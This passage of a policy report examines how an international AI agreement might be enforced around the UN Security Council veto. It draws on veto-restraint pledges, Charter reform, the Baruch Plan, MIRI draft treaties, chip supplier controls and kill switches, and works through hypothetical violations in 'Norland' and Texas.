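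An embargo on China would build on existing American export controls. An Assembly majority might persuade more countries to stop reselling chips to Chinese companies or renting computing power to them, but China would still have its own chipmakers, and many members trade too much with China to vote for an embargo. An embargo on the United States would be even less likely to succeed. During the Suez crisis, the Assembly could rely on American pressure to make Britain leave, but no country has similar leverage over the United States.

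## Can the veto be restrained or reformed?

The General Assembly can't override a veto, but a permanent member can always choose not to cast one. Since 2015, well over half of the UN's members have signed pledges calling for such restraint, and many also want to rewrite the Charter. These efforts concern wars, atrocities and fair representation rather than AI, so we can only infer how they might work in a case like Norland's.

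### Two pledges on mass atrocities

France launched the first pledge in August 2015 with Mexico's support. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Political Declaration on Suspension of Veto Powers in Cases of Mass Atrocities* (2015), it calls on the permanent members to voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocities. The Star's *Dozens of nations back French appeal to limit use of UN veto* (2015) reported that about 75 countries backed it at the start.

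The second pledge is a code of conduct that the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group launched in October 2015. The group consists of about two dozen small and medium-sized states that campaign for a more open Council. The table compares the two pledges.

| | French and Mexican declaration | ACT code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | Mass atrocities | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes |
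| Who would hold back | Permanent members | Any Council member, permanent or elected |
| What they would do | Refrain from using the veto, under a collective agreement | Not vote against a "credible draft resolution" to end or prevent the crimes |
| Supporters | 120 in July 2026 | 130 in January 2024, not all of them full UN members |
| Permanent members that have signed | France | France and Britain |

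The wording of the code comes from the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action against genocide*, and the number of its supporters comes from the ACT Group's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct* (2024). Support for the declaration has grown quickly recently. Eleven African countries joined it at a summit in Nairobi in May 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France says 11 more countries back limiting vetoes at UN Security Council* (2026). By July it had 120 supporters, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Conversation between Jean-Noël Barrot and Mexican Secretary of Foreign Affairs Roberto Velasco*. Nine more would bring it to two-thirds of the Assembly, though that threshold is only symbolic.

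China, Russia and the United States have cast every veto since 1989, and Tamil Guardian reported that none of them signed the code. France promised in 2015 not to use its veto in cases of mass atrocity, but neither France nor Britain was using its veto by then. So there is no evidence yet that either pledge has stopped a veto.

The code also leaves each government to judge whether a draft is "credible". In October 2023 France and Britain voted against a Russian draft calling for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza, objecting that it did not condemn Hamas. Only five members supported the draft, so these were not vetoes, but the votes show how easily a signatory can decide that the code doesn't apply. In 2013 Laurent Fabius, then France's foreign minister, had suggested a stricter test, in which the Secretary-General would determine whether mass crimes were taking place if fifty states asked.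 But he also wanted an exception for cases involving a permanent member's vital national interests, which would have excluded many of the most important cases.

### What would an AI pledge say?

Both pledges would already apply if a government used an AI system to massacre civilians. They would not cover Norland's training run, because breaking a licensing rule is not an atrocity. They also would not cover an accident in which a company lost control of a model, because atrocity crimes generally require intent.

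An AI pledge could read: "If the AI agency reports that it cannot verify a state's compliance, we will not vote against a draft resolution that requires the state to admit the agency's inspectors, preserve its records and pause a training run for up to ninety days." The agency's report would replace the vague test of credibility. The pledge would not cover sanctions or force, where the case for keeping the veto is strongest.

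A promise not to vote against a draft may be too weak for elected members. The ACT code lets them abstain, and a resolution fails if seven of the fifteen members abstain. All ten elected members abstained on Russia's biological weapons complaint in 2022. In an AI pledge, they could promise to vote in favour, but they would be making that commitment before seeing the agency's evidence.

As in 2015, the likely signatories are the governments least likely to veto. France would probably sign, since it has led the permanent members in calling for restraint, and Britain might. Many smaller states could follow, given how many raised AI in the Assembly's 2026 general debate, although mentioning a subject in a speech does not commit a government to anything. The United States rejects global controls on AI, Russia wants national ones, and China has not joined even the atrocity pledges.

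An exception might make the pledge more attractive to the United States and China. If it exempted vital national interests, as Fabius proposed, either country could claim that nearly any AI case qualified. A narrower exception would cover only data centres on a permanent member's own territory. China would then promise not to block inspections in Norland, and the United States would promise the same for its partners in the Gulf. Each would give up some power to protect its partners but would have a better chance of learning what the other's partners were doing.

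Governments could also put this promise in the AI agreement, which would make it a legal duty for any permanent member that joined. A veto cast in breach of the agreement would probably still defeat the resolution, because Article 27 of the Charter makes no exception for broken promises. But the agreement could set a penalty for the breach, such as the loss of a vote on the agency's board.

### A debate after every veto

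On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, known as the veto initiative, without a vote. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored it. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must debate the situation within ten working days, unless it takes up the same situation in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto may speak first but is not required to speak.

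Gaston lists twenty occasions between May 2022 and April 2026 when a veto triggered the rule. The Assembly dealt with six in emergency sessions and held separate debates on the other fourteen.

The fifteenth debate took place on 1 October 2026, ten working days after China and Russia vetoed the panel of experts on Iran. China's delegate, Sun Lei, said his country had voted "to uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", Global Issues reported. Hedda Samson of the European Union replied that no state should prevent the Council from functioning properly. Britain's ambassador said the Council and its sanctions committee would find it harder to do their work on Iran, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*.

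The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded at the start that the initiative "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action". He was due to send the Council a summary after the debate. The debate did not restore the panel, but it made China defend the veto in front of governments that have to apply the sanctions.

Russia considers such meetings a waste of money. In November 2025 its deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, told the Assembly that permanent members had used the veto 17 times since the initiative began, almost three times as often as in a comparable earlier period. She said the debates had cost about $1 million and achieved nothing practical (*Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*). India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, drew a similar conclusion in October 2026, saying that the number of vetoes since 2022 "tells a contrary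 story" to the initiative's promise (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026).

Evstigneeva's comparison exaggerates the increase. It compares about 43 months after the initiative with about 29 months before it, so the annual rate nearly doubled, from roughly 2.5 to 4.7, rather than tripled. The war in Gaza also accounts for nine of the twenty occasions on Gaston's list. Without them, the rate since 2022 would be about 2.75 a year, close to what it was before. This crude adjustment suggests that the initiative has neither provoked vetoes nor visibly deterred them, though nobody can count the vetoes that a government considered but did not cast.

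The initiative has changed some practices. Liechtenstein, the lead sponsor, assessed it after a year in *Use of the Veto* and unsurprisingly praised its "strong and immediate political relevance" (Wenaweser, 2023). By June 2026 the Council had included a chapter on the veto in its annual report for the third year (Wenaweser, 2026). Since 2025 the Assembly has also asked its president to include recommendations in the summary of each debate, but governments have seldom acted on them. In April 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, urged members to bring draft resolutions on the Strait of Hormuz, but the debate led to none.

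In Norland's case, a veto on day 42 of the training run would lead to a debate by day 56, sixteen days before the run ended. An emergency session could meet sooner and recommend an embargo, so the veto initiative would be a fallback for when nobody could gather the votes to call one. Members of the AI agreement could make the debate more useful by promising to bring a draft resolution to it and asking the agency's director general to speak.

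The rule has a larger gap in a case against the United States or China, because it applies only after a permanent member has cast a veto. If other members drop a draft because they expect a veto, no debate follows. The rule therefore gives the accused government another reason to press them to drop it.

### Why amending the Charter is so hard

A pledge leaves the legal power of the veto intact, and only an amendment could remove it. Under Article 108 of the Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 states, must vote for an amendment. Two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. Any of the five can therefore keep its veto by declining to ratify. The Charter also provides for a special conference to review the whole text, but its proposals would need the same ratifications.

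Yokota (2026) points out in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?* that governments often blur the stages of reform. Broad support for an idea must still be turned into an agreed text, and an adopted text takes effect only once enough states ratify it.

Members have enlarged the Council only once. By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, and the new states wanted seats. That December the Assembly voted to add four elected members, which raised the Council's size from eleven to fifteen and the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Of the permanent members, only the Nationalist government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five ratified the change anyway, and it took effect on 31 August 1965.

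So a permanent member's opposition in the Assembly isn't always final. But the enlargement left every veto in place and mainly gave the elected members a larger share of the seats.

### The negotiations in 2026

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of goals for the UN. Member states called for a larger and more representative Council, with priority for Africa, and promised to intensify efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including limits on its scope and use. The Pact specified neither the limits nor a deadline.

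The detailed work takes place in the intergovernmental negotiations, which the Assembly authorised in 2008. Delegates met in six rounds between January and June 2026 without producing a draft to negotiate over. On 28 July the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session, a step that IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) called an "annual ritual".

The main positions are far apart:

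| Bloc or country | New permanent seats | The veto |
|---|---|---|
| G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) | Yes, including seats for themselves | India says every permanent member should have it for as long as it exists |
| African Group | Two for Africa, with two more elected seats | Abolish it, or give it to the new permanent members too |
| Uniting for Consensus (twelve states, including Italy, Pakistan and South Korea) | None; elected members with longer terms instead | Opposed to giving it to more countries; Spain, a member, welcomes limits on its use |
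| France | Six: the G4 countries and two for Africa, in a Council of 25 | Voluntary restraint over mass atrocities |
| Russia | For Africa and Asia, but not for more Western countries | Keep it as the "cornerstone" of the UN |
| China | Emphasises more representation for developing countries | No change without consensus |

Most of these positions appear in the UN's automatic transcript of the June talks (2026). In September, Uniting for Consensus repeated its opposition to new permanent seats, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026). The newspaper Izvestia reported Russia's view on seats, and Xinhua reported China's insistence on consensus in *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026).

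The G4 countries say that more than 110 states support adding both permanent and elected members. That is over half the membership but about nineteen short of the number needed to adopt an amendment. Italy replied in June that many states had not stated a view and that some of the proposals counted together were incompatible. For example, an African seat that represents a region is different from a German seat that represents Germany.

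In January, the talks' co-chairs proposed fixed seats for regions as a compromise. The G4 said this ignored the majority's wish for new permanent members, and Egypt worried that even recording the idea would keep it in every later paper. Separately, several governments circulated a draft Assembly resolution on the existing duty to abstain in some disputes, but had not formally submitted it by the end of the session.

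### Would a larger Council help with AI?

The effect of adding permanent members to the Security Council would depend heavily on whether they received a veto. Under France's plan for seats, the number of permanent members would rise from five to eleven. If all of them had a veto, eleven governments instead of five could block sanctions on themselves, and more countries would have a permanent member willing to block sanctions for them.

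Suppose each veto holder had a 10% chance of vetoing a resolution on Norland, independently of the others. The chance of at least one veto would be 41% with five holders and 69% with eleven. Real governments don't decide independently, and Russia and China often vote together, so these figures only illustrate how each extra veto adds risk. India or Brazil might also object to a chip ban on principle, since both have long resisted technology controls they think favour richer states.

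If the new members had no veto, that risk would not grow, but the United States and China could still block any order against themselves. A Council with permanent seats for India, Brazil and two African states would have more legitimacy when writing AI rules for the whole world. Governments might also apply its sanctions more willingly, though there is little evidence for this because the Council has not expanded since 1965.

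Enlargement would create practical problems even without new vetoes. If the Council had 25 members and kept its present three-fifths threshold, a resolution would need fifteen votes rather than nine. The sanctions committees would also have 25 members, and any member could delay a decision if the committees still worked by consensus. Harish calls this an "effective or de facto veto" that even elected members hold. India knows the problem well, because China has used this kind of veto to block UN sanctions on militants based in Pakistan, IANS reported. An enlarged Council would need majority voting in its committees to blacklist a chip smuggler quickly.

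Reformers reply that this analysis puts speed ahead of consent. The many countries left out of the main AI governance efforts may refuse to join an agreement if five powers from 1945 control its enforcement. India adds that permanent seats without a veto would create a second class of permanent member and deepen the inequality that reform is meant to correct. On this view, a Council that most of the world accepts would enforce more, even if it acted more slowly, because fewer governments would ignore it.

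The argument about consent is strong, especially for rules that an AI agreement would impose on states outside it. It is less convincing as a case for more vetoes, because a country can have a say in a decision without being able to block it alone. One possible compromise is the G4's 2005 proposal that new permanent members not use the veto until a review fifteen years later, but the African Group wanted full rights from the start.

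Reformers can also point out that in the 1960s four of the five permanent members declined to vote for enlarging the Council and then ratified the change. The five gave up little in 1965, however, so the precedent supports adding seats more than limiting the veto. An amendment ending the veto over AI inspections would require the United States and China to ratify a loss of control over access to their own data centres.

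## Could an AI agreement be enforced without the Council?

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, on condition that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan failed. Recent drafts of AI agreements mostly try to work around the Council rather than change it. They rely on a council of their own, on the countries that make advanced chips, or on single states acting alone. None of these drafts is in force, so the evidence is limited to the failed 1946 negotiation, the wording of the drafts, and the record of treaties and export controls in other fields.

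### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Under it, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted severe and almost certain penalties for all of them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

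Baruch's main reason was speed. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time to debate a punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and penalties were working.

The Authority's monopoly was also meant to make cheating obvious. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation without having to work out what it was for. An AI agency that owned all the largest data centres would have the same advantage. Norland's smelter would be a violation whether its chips were used to train a model or to render films. But companies would have to hand over their largest data centres, which are some of the most expensive buildings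 in the world.

Much of the plan came from a State Department report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw that spring. The report's proposals relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They would also have spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Baruch added the end of the veto and the promise of swift punishment, which could have included an atomic attack. The threat was weaker than it sounded, because the United States had only about seven bombs that January. Delegates received the speech warmly, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

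Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later. Under it, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would apply to all atomic matters. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch's plan had the opposite fault, because it began with a survey of Soviet resources while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process after the survey and lost very little. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to show both first.

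At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Nobody had a veto in the Commission, but atomic control without the Soviet Union would have been pointless, so the abstentions were understood as a refusal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto in the Council and objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

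### Was the veto the real obstacle?

Dropping the veto clause probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. He and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Many American officials hoped to keep their nuclear monopoly, which they expected to last for years. And any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to target if war came.

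Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by declaring war, whatever the Council's voting rules were. If they were unwilling to do that, a majority vote in the Council would not stop the violator.

This argument applies well to the United States and China, which others could hardly sanction even without a veto. It is weaker for Norland, which depends on imported chips. The veto therefore matters most when other states could realistically sanction the accused.

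The Baruch Plan is only one case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. The two countries were also very unequal in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that rough parity in nuclear and conventional forces might have made a balanced bargain easier. The best American and Chinese AI models are more evenly matched, but the United States has far more computing power, so the two governments could still disagree about who should open up first.

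### Two drafts with different councils

Two draft treaties linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) came from the institute's governance team two months later. It revised many of the same articles and changed who would be in charge.

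Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require oversight of runs above 10²². Anyone with more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building. At the efficiency assumed in earlier examples, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a cluster that small would be too slow to make cheating worthwhile.

| | The book's treaty | The November 2025 paper |
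|---|---|---|
| Council members | Fifteen: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others added later if both agree |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority, one vote each | Consensus |
| Surprise inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus |
| Time to admit inspectors | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who must approve the inspectors | The state that asked for the inspection and the state to be inspected | The same |
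| Amendments | Adopted if no member state rejects them | Adopted by consensus of the council |

The book's treaty copies the Security Council's size and its five reserved seats but leaves out the veto. If China asked to inspect a data centre in Texas, eight votes would be enough to approve the request, and the United States could not block it alone. The United States could still vote, because the draft has no rule against members voting on their own cases. It could also object to one inspector after another. The agency's lists of pre-approved inspectors would limit this tactic but might not end it, since a government could try to withdraw its approval.

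Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an inspection, a finding that someone broke the agreement and a call for sanctions each need the consent of both members of the agreement's own council, the United States and China. The United States could therefore block any of these steps, and China could do the same to protect a site in Inner Mongolia. This gives the two countries more protection than the Security Council does, because nine members of the Security Council can at least hold a public meeting that nobody can veto.

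The paper partly makes up for this by giving both governments more information. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at any declared training run above the monitoring threshold, and it could not start until both had approved it in writing. The agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also keep using their own spies and satellites. If the United States shut Chinese inspectors out of a building, China would know at once that something was wrong. Each side would therefore have a good chance of noticing a breach by the other, but they would have no joint way to respond.

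Scher and colleagues make two fair points in defence of the two-member council: it reflects where power over AI lies, and a small group can change the rules more quickly. But a patron could still protect a state that has no seat. China, for example, could refuse indefinitely to approve an inspection in Norland. Adding India or the European Union to the council under the same rule would give another member the power to refuse.

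### When one state acts alone

The Security Council has a small role in both drafts. Each lists an appeal to it, along with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, among the steps a state should normally try before stronger measures. A state may skip all of these steps in an emergency. Scher and colleagues add that their council's recommendations could go to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as under the chemical weapons treaty, but they do not write a referral clause with a trigger or a deadline.

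The stronger measures are called protective actions. If a state has "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the limits or is about to, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The target may be a treaty member or a country that never joined. Any such action must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make the state stop. The drafts forbid using an attack to change a government or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

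The word "afterwards" matters because the attacking state judges the evidence first. In the two-member council, that state could then block a finding that it had acted wrongly. If China misjudged the evidence and sabotaged a data centre in Texas, the council could not say so without China's agreement.

The trigger is also lower than the drafts' references to human extinction suggest. Both drafts assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But a company using a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, through carelessness or while developing an ordinary commercial product. Bombing the data centre in response would surely be disproportionate, but a frightened government would be judging that in a hurry.

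States have written similar rights into treaties before. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus. If they could not agree on a joint response to a breach, each could act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring the agreed arrangements. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still in Cyprus. The AI drafts are stricter, since they forbid permanent occupation and require the attacker to state when it will stop, but the "sole aim" limit in the Cyprus treaty did not make Turkey leave.

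### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are force the Security Council has authorised and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The drafts describe stopping superintelligence as self-defence. Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, and the harm would depend on what the model could do and what happened to it later. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor, although Israel claimed self-defence.

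States that join the treaty could be said to consent to such attacks in advance. Consent can make foreign troops lawful, but a government that is about to be bombed will probably withdraw it. The African Union faced a similar problem in Burundi. Its founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state to stop atrocities, and in December 2015 it authorised 5,000 troops and threatened to send them without permission. Burundi refused to admit them, and African leaders dropped the plan the next month. Advance consent also faces a legal difficulty, because under Article 103 the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Nor does the argument cover countries that never joined the treaty.

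Under Article 53, regional organisations need the Council's authorisation for "enforcement action". The term clearly covers force, but states have mostly not applied it to trade sanctions. In 1960 the Organization of American States imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic. The Soviet Union asked the Council to approve them, hoping to establish that such measures needed Council approval, but the Council only took note of them.

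Economic pressure is therefore much easier to justify legally. A government that has made no promise to sell chips to Norland can stop selling them whenever it likes. If it has made such a promise, it may be able to suspend that promise under the law of countermeasures, which lets an injured state withhold something it owes a lawbreaker to make the lawbreaker comply. The UN's International Law Commission summarised the conditions in 2001. The injured state must normally ask for compliance first, and the measure must be proportionate, must be reversible as far as possible, and may not involve force. It is still unsettled whether states that were not injured can take countermeasures. An AI agreement could help by declaring that every member owes its obligations to all the others, and by listing the trade measures that members accept in advance.

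Countermeasures could not be justified against a country outside the agreement, because it would not have broken a promise. A supplier that had agreed to trade with that country would need another legal basis for stopping, such as the security exception in world trade law.

### Suppliers, markets and certificates

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), which applies the Baruch Plan's lessons to AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Nuclear control developed in roughly that way. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree among themselves what not to sell and to whom, without a Council order.

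Belfield proposes doing the same for advanced chips, and argues that it should be easier. Each of the goods that the nuclear group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. A register of chips could begin with reports from six firms. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them would fall behind once deliveries stopped. A state that complied again could resume buying chips.

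The book's treaty includes a similar rule. Its agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. It would be more careful about sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, because a country with its own factory could leave the treaty and keep making chips.

Suppliers can also make exceptions for countries they favour. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers to exempt it from their main rule. Companies can also evade export controls. During the Cold War, Western governments jointly controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan used false papers to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian firm supplied the tools' control systems. Western governments discovered the sale only after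 the machines were in use.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards for AI. Members would not import products made with AI from uncertified countries or export specialised chips to them. The closest working example is probably the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no power to impose penalties, but banks treat the countries on its lists as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being on its "grey list" cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

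Restricting market access may be the only peaceful way for outsiders to put pressure on the United States, since its companies need foreign customers. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about half of its revenue abroad in 2024. A coalition of middle powers, perhaps the European Union, Japan, India and Brazil, could threaten to block American AI companies' sales until inspectors were back in Texas. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the coalition badly, because its own businesses and governments use American AI every day. The United States could also threaten each member separately with tariffs or the loss of military protection, and the first to give way would suffer least. The coalition would need to agree beforehand on how to compensate members that Washington singled out.

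Norland would be much worse off, because its main chip suppliers could cut it off without anyone's approval and monitor the ban together, as governments already do with North Korea. Enforcement outside the Council is therefore most promising against the states that the Council can already sanction when no permanent member protects them, but China or Russia could no longer stop it with a veto.

### Legitimacy and escalation

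Critics could object that both the supplier group and the two-member council let a few rich or powerful countries set rules for everyone else. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, more than 190 states would have no vote on an inspection in their own territory, and members would consider it unlawful for countries that refused to join to own large AI clusters. This would be more unequal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which at least gives all its members a say at its review conferences and in the IAEA.

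Defenders have two decent replies. Belfield notes that the United States already decides who gets advanced chips through its export controls, and that a certification scheme would at least offer every country the same way to regain access. He concedes that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the scheme. Scher and colleagues would argue that the danger is urgent and that the two governments with the most AI have to act first. They admit that their plan could help authoritarian governments, leak secrets and end the American lead.

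Urgency may justify a small group for a year or two, but it is a poor reason to leave other countries without a vote for the decades described in the paper. The fifteen-seat council seems better on this point, and an elected member's vote would give smaller states a reason to accept its findings. However, the United States and China might never agree to be outvoted.

Escalation is the more dangerous problem. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, which would probably break its promise not to retaliate, especially if people had died. The agreement could also make an attack easier to plan, since members must tell the agency where their large clusters are. Stalin's government had a similar fear about inspectors in 1946.

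MIRI's *Summary* answers that governments which understood the danger might attack even without an agreement, and that the agreement would first give them other options: verification, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to leave. Clear rules could also reduce miscalculation, because governments would know in advance what might provoke an attack. This is a good answer to the charge that the treaty creates the risk of war, since a government that believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence would not wait for a treaty to authorize an attack.

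It is weaker as a defence of the clause itself. The paper cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for protective action. But inspectors have since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and files are much easier to hide than uranium, so an attack on a data centre might leave the attacker knowing less than before about where the model was. The drafts could keep sanctions and agreed cyber measures but require a council vote for military force. That would make a military response slower, and in the two-member council it would protect both leading AI states from force completely, but the drafts would no longer suggest that one government's reading of the evidence is enough to justify an attack.

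### A forbidden run in Texas

Suppose the United States has joined one of these arrangements. It then sends inspectors away from a declared data centre in Texas that holds 100,000 H100s, and starts a forbidden training run. Detection is immediate because the breach is open.

Under either MIRI draft, the United States has five days to explain itself to a state that complains, and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has called for an inspection. Even if the council votes immediately, the process can take six days, enough time for the data centre to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. The council could act sooner if it treated the expulsion as a violation, but even then a vote would probably come too late to keep the run below the limit.

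The table shows how each design would handle the case. The first row shows what would happen if the permanent members had accepted Baruch's idea for AI and kept today's requirement of nine votes.

| Design | Who decides | Who can block | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council with no veto over AI violations | Nine of its fifteen members | Any seven members, but no country alone | A binding order and sanctions, which few would dare to enforce |
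| The book's treaty | Eight of fifteen council members | Any eight members, but no country alone | A finding of violation, a call for sanctions and perhaps a recommendation to use protective actions |
| The November 2025 paper | The United States and China together | Either of them | No joint response; China decides what to do by itself |
| Supplier coalition | Each government that controls a part of the supply chain | The United States, for chips designed there | Little effect on this run, and slow pressure on later ones |
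| Market certification | Each importing government | Nobody centrally, but each importer can opt out | American AI companies lose sales wherever governments apply the ban |
| Protective action | One state | Nobody in advance | Sabotage or an attack, with a risk of nuclear war |
| Mutual kill switches | China alone | Nobody, if the switches work | The chips stop within minutes |

If the data centre were in Inner Mongolia, the supplier coalition would be stronger, because it could build on existing export controls. The other rows would change little apart from the names.

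The last row comes from a list of options that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could put switches in each other's large clusters that permanently shut them down. New chips could instead need regular approval from several countries and stop working if one of those countries withheld it, much like snapback. A third option would put the most important clusters in other countries, where the hosts could seize them, much as the 1946 report proposed spreading atomic plants around the world.

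Kill switches would avoid a vote and an attack, and they would be easier to defend legally, because each country would have agreed to them and nobody would be using force on its territory. But they would work only in chips that had them, so a country could evade them by keeping older chips or secretly making new ones without switches. A hacker or a false alarm could shut down a hospital's AI system along with a forbidden training run. In a crisis over Taiwan, the American and Chinese governments might each be tempted to switch off the other's data centres before losing their own. Requiring the AI agency to confirm a breach before the switch worked would reduce these risks, though it would bring back some of the delay. The current American administration seems very unlikely to let China hold such a switch, even with that condition.
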